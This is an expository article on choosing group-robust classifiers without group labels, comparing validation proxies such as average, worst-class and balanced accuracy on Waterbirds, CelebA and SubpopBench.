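# Choosing a group-robust classifier without group labels: validation proxies and how they fail

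## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the selection problem

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A classifier with high average accuracy can still be wrong often on a small part of the data. One common cause is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that learned to recognise pneumonia from hospital-specific metal tokens in X-rays rather than signs of disease.

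Researchers have published many training methods that reduce this kind of failure. Users who try these methods end up with a *candidate pool*, a set of trained models that differ in method, hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), random seed or stopping point. Only some of these models are robust, and users have to pick one. They usually score every candidate on validation data (examples kept out of training) that someone has annotated with the spurious attribute. Without these annotations, they need a *proxy*, a selection score that doesn't require them.

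### Classes, attributes and groups

Most of the research relies on two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of each class appears on the matching background, so a network that classified images by background alone would get 95 per cent of them right.

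CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. About 24 per cent of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2 per cent of the men.

A *group* is the set of examples that share both a class and an attribute value. Each of these datasets has two classes and two attribute values, so it has four groups. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the training shares come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023).

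| Dataset | Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
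| | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |

Some papers report these group sizes under the wrong names. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists 3,682 training images of waterbirds and makes landbirds on water the smallest group. Kirichenko and colleagues list the group sizes in an order that implies the same error, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats it. The dataset's creators say that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land. The error swaps bird and background together, so the four subsets stay the same and only their names change. However, it makes waterbirds 77 per cent of the training set instead of 23, which matters for any score that depends on which class is rare. A smaller misprint gives the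 landbird test groups 2,225 images each, but the test set's total of 5,794 only adds up with 2,255.

A *minority group* is one that is rare within its class, usually because it breaks the spurious correlation. The minority groups in Waterbirds are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. CelebA has only one by this definition, blond men, who are 6 per cent of the blond class. Usage varies, however. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also counts non-blond men as a minority, although they are nearly half of their class, and another well-known paper applies the term to non-blond women, the largest group.

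Two text datasets complete the usual set of four. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence are associated with contradiction. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples and contains pairs where the second sentence includes a negation but still follows from the first. In CivilComments, a model identifies toxic online comments, and the attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, which give sixteen overlapping groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes these four datasets in SubpopBench, a benchmark of twelve. The other eight are MetaShift (cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors), three sets of chest X-rays, a set of clinical notes and three datasets whose test images contain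 attributes absent from training.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Write $A_g(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on group $g$, that is, the fraction of the group's examples that $f$ classifies correctly, and $p_g$ for the group's share of the data. Then

$$\text{average accuracy}(f)=\sum_g p_g\,A_g(f),\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_g A_g(f).$$

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call worst-group accuracy the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations. (Their printed formula has "≠" where it should have "=", and so as it stands describes an error rate.)

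Suppose two models have these accuracies on data with the group shares of the Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| waterbird on water | 22% | 99% | 95% |
| landbird on water | 3.8% | 80% | 90% |
| waterbird on land | 1.2% | 60% | 88% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **97.8%** | **94.7%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **60%** | **88%** |

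A is about 3 points ahead of B on average accuracy but 28 points behind on worst-group accuracy. The rankings differ because average accuracy weights each group by its share of the images. A leads by 4 points on the two large groups, which have a combined weight of 0.95, and this adds 3.8 points to its lead in average accuracy. It trails by 28 points on waterbirds on land, but that group has a weight of only 0.012, so the deficit reduces the lead by a third of a point. Out of 1,000 images, A misclassifies about 22 and B about 53. Among the twelve that show waterbirds on land, A misclassifies about five and B one or two.

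The comparison also depends on which group shares are used as weights. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, because keeping the 5 per cent minority share from training would have left too few images for a stable estimate. Weighted by the validation counts, A's average falls to 87.3 per cent and B's to 92.3, so the robust model now leads by 5 points. An evenly split validation set therefore carries group information even after the group labels are deleted, since its makers had to know the backgrounds to build it. When they report average test accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues correct for the even split by weighting each group by its training share. They warn that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data.

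CelebA could not be rebalanced in this way, and its validation set has only 182 images of blond men, so each image changes the measured accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. For a model whose true accuracy on blond men is 80 per cent, the standard error is about 3 points. Even someone with every group label therefore cannot reliably tell which of two models with similar accuracy on this group is better.

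Worst-group accuracy is also limited because it measures how many members of each group a model classifies correctly, not how reliable a given prediction is. A CelebA model with 90 per cent accuracy on every group would identify 162 of the 180 blond men in the test set, but it would also label about 750 of the 7,535 non-blond men as blond, so more than four in five of the men it labelled blond would not be. Yang and colleagues found that, in trained models, the lowest precision of any class (the share of that class's predictions that are correct) tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. Worst-group accuracy remains the usual target of robust selection, but users who care about false alarms also need a metric such as precision.

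### Training methods that fill the pool

**Empirical risk minimisation (ERM)** is ordinary training. It minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. It uses no group labels. Since 95 per cent of Waterbirds follows the background rule, a network can greatly reduce its average loss by learning the background. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, ERM with standard settings reached 97.3 per cent average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0 per cent on the worst group.

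**GroupDRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group, $\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then scales the update to the network by the weight of the current example's group. It needs a group label for every training example, and it is sensitive to its settings. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted practically every training image, which left no worst-group training loss to reduce, and GroupDRO scored 41.1 per cent on CelebA's worst group, the same as ERM. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, GroupDRO scored 86.7 per cent and ERM 37.8. After a wider search over settings, with worst-group validation accuracy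 used to decide when to stop training, GroupDRO reached 91.4 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds and 93.5 per cent on average. ERM reached 63.7 and 97.0, so the two differed much as models B and A do.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method, **JTT**, that uses no group labels in training. JTT first trains an ERM model for a small number of epochs, $T$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch on data in which each of those examples appears $\lambda$ times. The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on the spurious attribute, so its mistakes come disproportionately from minority groups. JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent on CelebA. It adds two hyperparameters, $T$ and $\lambda$, to those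 of ERM, and its performance depends on them. On Waterbirds, for example, worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and dropped on either side.

**Last-layer retraining** keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only the final linear layer, which turns those features into a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ERM networks learn the bird as well as the background. One network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on ordinary Waterbirds test images but scored 93.7 per cent when the birds were shown on plain grey, so its errors came largely from how the last layer weighted the features. Their version of the method, Deep Feature Reweighting, replaces that layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. In 2022 this gave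 worst-group accuracies of 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on CelebA. The only hyperparameter to tune was the strength of the penalty on the new layer's weights.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and chose both the combination and the epoch. Training on Waterbirds ran for 360 epochs, so the pool could contain up to 18,000 candidate models per method.

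### Where group labels enter

Researchers can use group labels to train a model, to select one from the pool, and to evaluate the selected model. Claims that a method needs no group labels often apply only to training. The original experiments for the four methods used group labels as follows.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | not required, though Liu and colleagues used them to tune their ERM baseline |
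| GroupDRO | for every training example | yes |
| JTT | none | yes |
| Last-layer retraining | for the held-out data that refits the last layer | yes, from the same held-out data |

JTT is the clearest case. Liu and colleagues set $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set, and they leave removing this reliance to future work. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT lost most of its advantage. Last-layer retraining uses annotated validation examples differently, to fit the model itself. Kirichenko and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that anyone who has such labels should use them to build a better model and not merely to tune one. Idrissi and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that group information matters much more for model selection than for training.

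Annotating a validation set takes less work than annotating a training set, but someone still has to know which attribute to label. In Waterbirds, the attribute is known because Sagawa and colleagues put it there. In a hospital's archive, it may be a tag, a stripe or a medical device in the corner of an X-ray, as in the examples Ye and colleagues give from a real chest X-ray dataset. A user who has not noticed the tag cannot label it. For this reason, Yang and colleagues call the setting where attributes are known in neither training nor validation the hardest and most realistic of the three they tested. In the other two, attributes were known in both training and validation or only in validation.

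Every study of proxies still uses group labels on some test data for evaluation, because computing worst-group accuracy requires them. The experimenter hides the labels while using the proxy to choose a classifier, then uses them to measure that classifier's worst-group accuracy.

### Measuring how well a proxy selects

Let $W(f)$ be the true worst-group accuracy of candidate $f$ and $S(f)$ its proxy score. Following the proxy means taking the candidate $f_S$ with the highest $S$. *Oracle selection* means taking the candidate $f^*$ with the highest $W$. The *regret* of the proxy is the worst-group accuracy it gives up:

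$$\text{regret}=W(f^*)-W(f_S).$$

If the pool contains only models A and B, and the proxy is average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data, the regret is 28 points. A proxy that picks B has zero regret, even if its scores look odd otherwise.

Interpreting a regret figure requires knowing which oracle it is measured against and which models were candidates. Yang and colleagues use an oracle that selects on test labels, and they report each selection score's shortfall from it as a negative number. This is a strict standard because picking the highest of many noisy test results benefits from luck, and even a person selecting with a fully annotated validation set would show some regret. If the oracle instead selects on validation labels and the chosen models are compared on the test set, a proxy's choice can score higher than the oracle's by chance. The candidates in Yang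 and colleagues' comparison were checkpoints from a single training run, so each score was used only to decide when to stop training. A proxy that works well for this may still be poor at choosing between GroupDRO and JTT.

*Rank correlation* uses the whole pool. Sort the $M$ candidates once by proxy score and once by true worst-group accuracy, and let $d_i$ be the difference between candidate $i$'s two positions. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

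$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It tells a user whether the proxy carries information about robustness in general, but selection depends only on the top of the list. Imagine twenty candidates and a proxy that orders nineteen of them perfectly but puts the least robust one first. Its rank correlation is 0.71, which looks respectable, and it selects the worst model in the pool. A proxy that puts the best candidate first and reverses the other nineteen has a correlation of −0.71 and no regret at all.

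The *hit rate*, a more practical measure, is how often the selected model reaches a robustness threshold fixed in advance, say 80 per cent worst-group accuracy, over many datasets, pools or repeated runs. It suits a user who needs a good enough model and doesn't mind if it is two points worse than the best one. It also distinguishes a proxy that always loses 5 points from one that usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 50, even when both have an average regret of 5. But the hit rate depends heavily on the pool. If no candidate reaches the threshold, every proxy scores zero, and if all of them do, even random selection scores 100 per cent. The hit rate therefore needs to be reported alongside those of oracle selection and random selection.

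## What is lost when models are chosen by average accuracy

Average accuracy on a random held-out part of the data requires no group labels, so it is the default proxy for anyone who lacks them. But it tends to favour candidate models that rely on the spurious attribute.

### Why ordinary validation rewards the spurious attribute

A random split gives the validation data roughly the same group shares as the training data, so the background is evidence about the bird. Suppose a blurred bird on a land background looks 70 per cent likely to be a waterbird, judging by the bird alone. Only 5 per cent of waterbirds appear on land, compared with 95 per cent of landbirds, so the background divides the odds of "waterbird" by 19. Odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 57, a probability of 11 per cent. The classifier with the highest average accuracy would therefore predict "landbird". It would do the same for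 every bird on land that looks less than 95 per cent likely to be a waterbird, and most of the resulting mistakes would be on waterbirds on land. More validation data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of average accuracy more precise.

The group shares also determine how large a failure the average can hide. Suppose candidate $f$ trails another candidate by $b$ points on a group with share $p$ and leads it by $a$ points on everything else. Then $f$ has the higher average whenever

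$$(1-p)\,a > p\,b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b < \frac{1-p}{p}\,a.$$

| Group | Data | Share | Deficit that a one-point lead elsewhere cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| blond men | CelebA validation set | 0.92% | 108 points |
| waterbirds on land | Waterbirds, training shares | 1.2% | 85 points |
| waterbirds on land | Waterbirds, evenly split validation set | 11.1% | 8 points |

In CelebA, a candidate that misclassifies all 182 blond men in the validation set has higher average accuracy than one that classifies them all correctly if it gets 183 more of the other 19,685 images right. Average accuracy can still identify a robust model when the candidates are nearly tied on the large groups, but such ties are uncommon because the methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower accuracy on the large groups somewhat.

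### Settings that trade one accuracy for the other

JTT's two extra hyperparameters show how this trade-off arises. The first is $\lambda$, the factor by which JTT upweights the first model's mistakes when training the second. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that these mistakes included 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1 per cent of the mistakes. This implies about 257 mistakes, of which only about four were landbirds on land. With $\lambda=100$, the value that worst-group selection chose, waterbirds on land would grow from 1 per cent of the training data to about 16 per cent, and landbirds on land would shrink from 73 per cent to about 13. The second model therefore trains much more on rare groups and much less on the group that dominates an ordinary validation set. It scored 93.3 per cent on average, compared with 97.3 for ERM. On CelebA the gap was wider,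 88.0 against 95.6.

The number of first-stage epochs, $T$, has a similar effect. If the first model trains for too long, it also fits the minority images and leaves few mistakes to upweight, so the second stage becomes ordinary ERM. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 also turns JTT into ERM. Tuning JTT for average accuracy therefore favors settings that turn it back into ERM.

General training settings matter too. Liu and colleagues report that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty on large weights and more epochs. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small artificial problem with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. ERM classified the majority groups by the spurious feature and memorised the minority examples using the noise features. Sampling every group at the same rate fixed this, but only if training stopped early enough, because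 worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size also worked.

Methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes face the same timing problem in their first stage. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, plot the worst-group accuracy that earlier group-discovery methods reach on Waterbirds as the stopping point varies. With exact stopping it is 79 per cent, and without it 68. ERM scores 61 on the same plot and GroupDRO with human group labels 87, so poor timing wastes 11 of the 18 points that group discovery can add to ERM. Someone who stopped the first model at its highest average accuracy would tend to stop too late. (XRM, their own method, infers groups from two networks' mistakes on held-out data and needs no early stopping.)

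Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, measured how much worst-group accuracy can depend on hyperparameters. They trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets, using ERM and eight more specialised methods, with 16 random hyperparameter combinations for each method. Within the recommended ranges, the worst combination's worst-group accuracy was at most 30 per cent of the best combination's. If the best scored 80 per cent, for example, the worst would score 24 or less. The gap was larger on datasets with more groups or classes.

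One of these datasets was UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban from country cars. It has two spurious attributes, the background and an object placed beside the car, which gives eight groups. The dataset's creators had reported poor worst-group accuracy for every method they tried. With careful selection, Joshi and colleagues improved on those figures by 23 per cent on average and by up to 37 per cent. Because they selected models using validation data with group labels, these results show how much worst-group accuracy can be lost through poor selection, but not how much is lost by selecting on average accuracy.

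### The same methods under two selection rules

Liu and colleagues tested that directly by tuning three methods on the same validation sets, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The methods were JTT; CVaR DRO, which minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the training examples; and Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for that network to fit. None uses group labels in training. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

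| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The losses in worst-group accuracy range from 14 to 53 points. When JTT is tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy is almost the same as Sagawa and colleagues found for ERM with standard settings, which was 60.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 41.1 per cent on CelebA. This would be expected if the selection rule favours settings that make JTT behave like ERM. CelebA is the better guide to ordinary practice, because the evenly split Waterbirds validation set already gives the minority groups half the weight.

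Idrissi and colleagues made a broader comparison of seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Four of the methods only balance the data: they either discard examples until all classes (or groups) are equally large, or keep every example and sample the rare classes (or groups) more often. The researchers ran each of the 50 hyperparameter combinations five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets. Both selection rules used validation data, so the loss in accuracy is not inflated by selecting models with test labels.

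| Method | Group labels in training | Selection by worst group | Selection by average | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | no | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class resampling | no | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group resampling | yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

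Every method loses at least 10 points, but only class subsampling loses more than 20. ERM with group labels used only for selection scores 73.5 per cent, higher than the 65.6 per cent for GroupDRO with group labels used only for training. Selecting by average accuracy also moves JTT from slightly above ERM to below it, so the selection rule can change which method scores higher.

Group subsampling loses the least. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling was less sensitive to the weight penalty and stayed stable over long training runs. This may be why it loses less, since a poor selection rule is less likely to pick a bad model when most settings give a reasonable one. But stability alone is not enough, because class subsampling loses the most.

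### Later comparisons on CelebA

*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on CelebA without validation group labels. It proposes hiding the image regions a trained network relies on most, then training the network for one more epoch. This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for DivDis, the next best method without group labels, which trains several classifiers to disagree. MaskTune uses a single extra epoch and the same masking threshold for every task, so there are few settings for a poor selection rule to get wrong.

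The rest of that comparison adds less evidence than it seems to. Its figures for CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT without validation labels are the ones Liu and colleagues obtained, and Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) copied them from MaskTune in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, so all three papers report the same experiment on these methods. Taghanaki and colleagues also list ERM at 47.2 per cent as a method without validation group labels, but the same figure appears in the results of Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM with those labels. This makes JTT, at 40.6 per cent, look worse than ERM, although JTT roughly matches the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings.

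Arefin and colleagues add a new test using their own method, CoBalT, which balances the training data across visual concepts that it discovers without labels. They compared three criteria for deciding when to stop training: accuracy on the worst human-labelled group, accuracy on the worst group inferred from the concepts, and average accuracy. The results below are worst-group test accuracies with standard deviations. ColorMNIST consists of coloured digits, and in the training data 99.5 per cent of each class appears in a colour specific to that class.

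| Stopping criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst human-labelled group | 90.6 ± 0.7% | 88.0 ± 2.5% | 79.0 ± 4.3% |
| Worst inferred group | 89.0 ± 1.6% | 89.2 ± 1.2% | 73.5 ± 2.1% |
| Average accuracy | 90.6 ± 0.7% | 81.1 ± 2.7% | 74.5 ± 2.0% |

Stopping by average accuracy loses nothing on Waterbirds and about 7 points on CelebA. The 4.5-point loss on ColorMNIST is hard to distinguish from noise. These losses are much smaller than JTT's, partly because average accuracy was used only to choose when to stop a method that was already balancing its data. The evenly split validation set also helps the Waterbirds result.

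### Two selectors on the same validation images

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed the selection score and kept the validation images fixed. It used UrbanCars, with 125 validation images in each of the eight groups. One selector scored models by their lowest group accuracy, and the other by average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data. In training, the background and the object each match the car's label 95 per cent of the time, and only 10 of the 4,000 cars with each label have both attributes mismatched. Misclassifying every car in one of these mismatched groups therefore lowers the weighted average by only 0.125 percentage points.

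An ordinary random sample of 1,000 images would contain only one or two cars from each of these groups. The weighted average here uses 125, so a lack of rare examples cannot explain which models were chosen. Computing the weights requires group labels, so the experiment simulates ordinary validation under unusually good conditions.

The classifiers were linear layers on top of fixed features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Two of the methods also use 256 pairs of images that show the same car but differ in either the background or the other object in the image. GRIT finds the directions in which the features of paired images differ and removes them before fitting the classifier. Prediction consistency penalises the classifier for scoring the two images in a pair differently. The selectors chose the epoch and either the number of directions or the strength of the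 penalty. Learning rates and weight penalties were the same under both selectors.

| Method (background pairs + object pairs) | Worst-group test accuracy, selection by lowest group | Worst-group test accuracy, selection by weighted average | Weighted average test accuracy, selection by lowest group | Weighted average test accuracy, selection by weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.4% | 15.3% | 83.1% | 94.6% |
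| ERM with GRIT's optimiser settings | 20.6% | 27.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Prediction consistency (128 + 128) | 68.3% | 29.9% | 87.5% | 97.2% |
| GRIT (256 + 0) | 56.7% | 49.3% | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| GRIT (128 + 128) | 71.9% | 51.7% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| GRIT (54 + 202) | 67.9% | 42.8% | 89.5% | 95.2% |
| GRIT (0 + 256) | 43.8% | 44.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

With equal numbers of both pair types, using the weighted selector for prediction consistency raises average accuracy by about 10 points but lowers worst-group accuracy by 38 points. This happens because the selector tends to pick the smallest available penalty, which nearly switches the method off. It did so in 12 of 15 cases across all the collections of pairs that Bai and colleagues tried. For GRIT, it typically chose a model from epochs 35 to 100, while the worst-group selector usually chose one from the first seven epochs.

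The selection rule also changes which training data look best. A mixture of 54 background pairs and 202 object pairs is 11 points better than 256 background pairs when the model is selected by worst-group accuracy, but 6.5 points worse when it is selected by weighted average accuracy. A researcher who used ordinary validation would conclude that the mixture harms robustness, when the harm comes from how the final model was selected.

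Selecting by average accuracy does not always give a worse model. GRIT with object pairs alone scores about the same under both selectors, and ERM with GRIT's optimiser settings scores higher under the weighted average (27.4 per cent) than under worst-group selection (20.6 per cent). The ERM result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points under worst-group selection. Noise in the worst-group selector may be part of the reason. For a model that gets 20 per cent of a group right, an accuracy measured on 125 images has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the selector takes the lowest of eight such measurements.

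## Choosing with class labels alone

A validation set without group labels still has class labels, which are needed to measure accuracy. A user can therefore compute accuracy for each class, then choose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy or the smallest accuracy gap between classes. These scores keep a large class from hiding errors on a small one. They may also reveal errors on a minority group, depending on how that group's accuracy varies with accuracy on the rest of its class.

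### Four scores and how to compute them

Let $A_y(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on class $y$, that is, the share of validation examples labelled $y$ that $f$ classifies correctly. With $C$ classes,

$$\text{worst-class accuracy}=\min_y A_y,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_y A_y,$$

$$\text{class gap}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|A_i-A_j\right|.$$

The class gap is the difference in accuracy between two classes, averaged over all pairs of classes. This version comes from *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023), which uses it to decide when to stop training. Users choose the candidate with the smallest class gap or, if they use another score, the one with the highest value.

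Worst-class F1 also penalizes false positives. It is the lowest $F1_y$ over the classes, where $F1_y = 2P_yA_y/(P_y+A_y)$, $P_y$ is the precision for class $y$, and $A_y$ is the accuracy on examples of that class.

The table gives all four scores for models A and B from the earlier Waterbirds example and for a third classifier that uses only the background. Their worst-group accuracies are 60, 88 and 0 per cent. "Training shares" means a validation set as skewed as the training data, and "even split" means the actual Waterbirds validation set.

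| Score | A, training shares | B, training shares | Background only, training shares | A, even split | B, even split | Background only, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 97.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 50.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 84.5% | 92.0% | 50.0% |
| Class gap (points) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Worst-class F1 | 95.4% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 73.5% | 84.0% | 30.8% |

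With training shares, all four scores rank B below the background classifier, which ignores the bird. The background gives the right answer for 95 per cent of each class, so getting both minority groups entirely wrong lowers each class's accuracy by only 5 points and leaves no gap between the classes. With the even split, three of the scores select B by a wide margin. The class gap still selects the background classifier, which is now 50 per cent accurate on both classes and so still has no gap.

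### How far a minority group can move its class

Suppose a class contains two groups and the minority makes up a share $q$ of it. The class's accuracy is then the share-weighted mean

$$A_y=(1-q)\,A_{\text{majority}}+q\,A_{\text{minority}}.$$

If the majority's accuracy stays fixed, raising the minority's accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent raises $A_y$ by $100q$ points. Blond men make up 5.7 per cent of the blond class in CelebA's training data, so their accuracy can change the class's accuracy by at most 5.7 points. That is better than balanced accuracy, which it can change by at most 2.9 points, and average accuracy, which it can change by at most 0.9.

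Consider two models that differ greatly on blond men and slightly on blond women:

| Model | Blond women | Blond men | Blond class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on gender | 85% | 45% | 82.7% |
| Robust | 83% | 80% | 82.8% |

The robust model is 35 points more accurate on blond men but only 0.1 points more accurate on the blond class as a whole. On CelebA's validation set, where 182 of the 3,056 blond faces are men, it would classify about six more faces correctly. But the two models would disagree on at least 121 faces, so chance alone shifts the difference by about 11 faces (the square root of 121). If the robust model's accuracy on blond women were 82 per cent instead of 83, its class accuracy would fall to 81.9 per cent, below the other model's. A 35-point gain on blond men offsets a loss of only 2.1 points on blond women.

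Class accuracy is therefore a poor direct measure of accuracy on a small minority group. It is a useful proxy when something else affects accuracy on the minority and the rest of the class in the same direction, as class imbalance often does. About 85 per cent of CelebA's training faces are not blond, so an ERM model tends to predict "not blond" when the image is ambiguous. This lowers accuracy on blond women and lowers it even more on blond men. Giving the blond class more weight in training corrects this bias and improves accuracy on both groups. Class accuracy then rises mainly because of the women, who make up most of the blond class. In SubpopBench, with models selected by worst-class accuracy, ERM reached 57.6 per cent accuracy on CelebA's worst group, while sampling the two classes equally often reached 74.1 per cent.

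### Deciding when to stop training

The largest test of these scores is SubpopBench, in which Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They recorded validation scores throughout each training run, chose the point where a given score was best, and compared the worst-group test accuracy there with the best the run reached. The table shows the mean of this gap, called regret, in percentage points. The main comparison covers six datasets that they call representative, and an appendix covers all twelve. The column for the other six is calculated from the appendix figures.

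| Score | Six main datasets | Other six | All twelve | CelebA (± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.0 ± 6.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 ± 5.4 |
| Class gap | 2.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 6.1 ± 9.1 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 ± 10.4 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 12.2 ± 10.3 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 18.6 ± 12.0 |

AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Worst-class accuracy has the lowest mean regret on both the six main datasets and the other six. On 10 of the 12 datasets, no other score that Yang and colleagues tried beat it. Its advantage over overall accuracy shrinks from 13 points on the main datasets to about 2.4 on the others.

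These figures measure only how well a score works for choosing when to stop training, not for choosing hyperparameters or methods. Regret is also unevenly distributed across runs. It cannot be negative here, so a mean of 5.0 with a spread of 6.3 on CelebA implies that many runs lost little and some lost far more than 5 points.

Worst-class F1 is a poor selection criterion on CelebA because robust models there produce more false positives. One JTT model in the benchmark had a worst-group accuracy of 48.3 per cent and a worst-class F1 of 85.2. A model trained with Balanced Softmax, a loss that corrects for class frequencies, had a worst-group accuracy of 83.3 per cent but a worst-class F1 of 76.1. Both models had an AUROC of 98.6 per cent, so AUROC could not separate them.

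### The test of balanced classes

If class scores work mainly by correcting class imbalance, they should help less where the classes are equal in size. The next table sorts the twelve datasets by imbalance, measured as the largest class's share of the training data minus the smallest's. The third column gives Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (attribute and class are unrelated) to 1 (either determines the other). The last column gives the regret a user avoids by stopping on worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy.

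| Dataset | Class imbalance (points) | Cramér's V | Regret, worst-class accuracy | Regret, overall accuracy | Regret avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 | 0.32 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| CheXpert | 80 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| CelebA | 70 | 0.31 | 5.0 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
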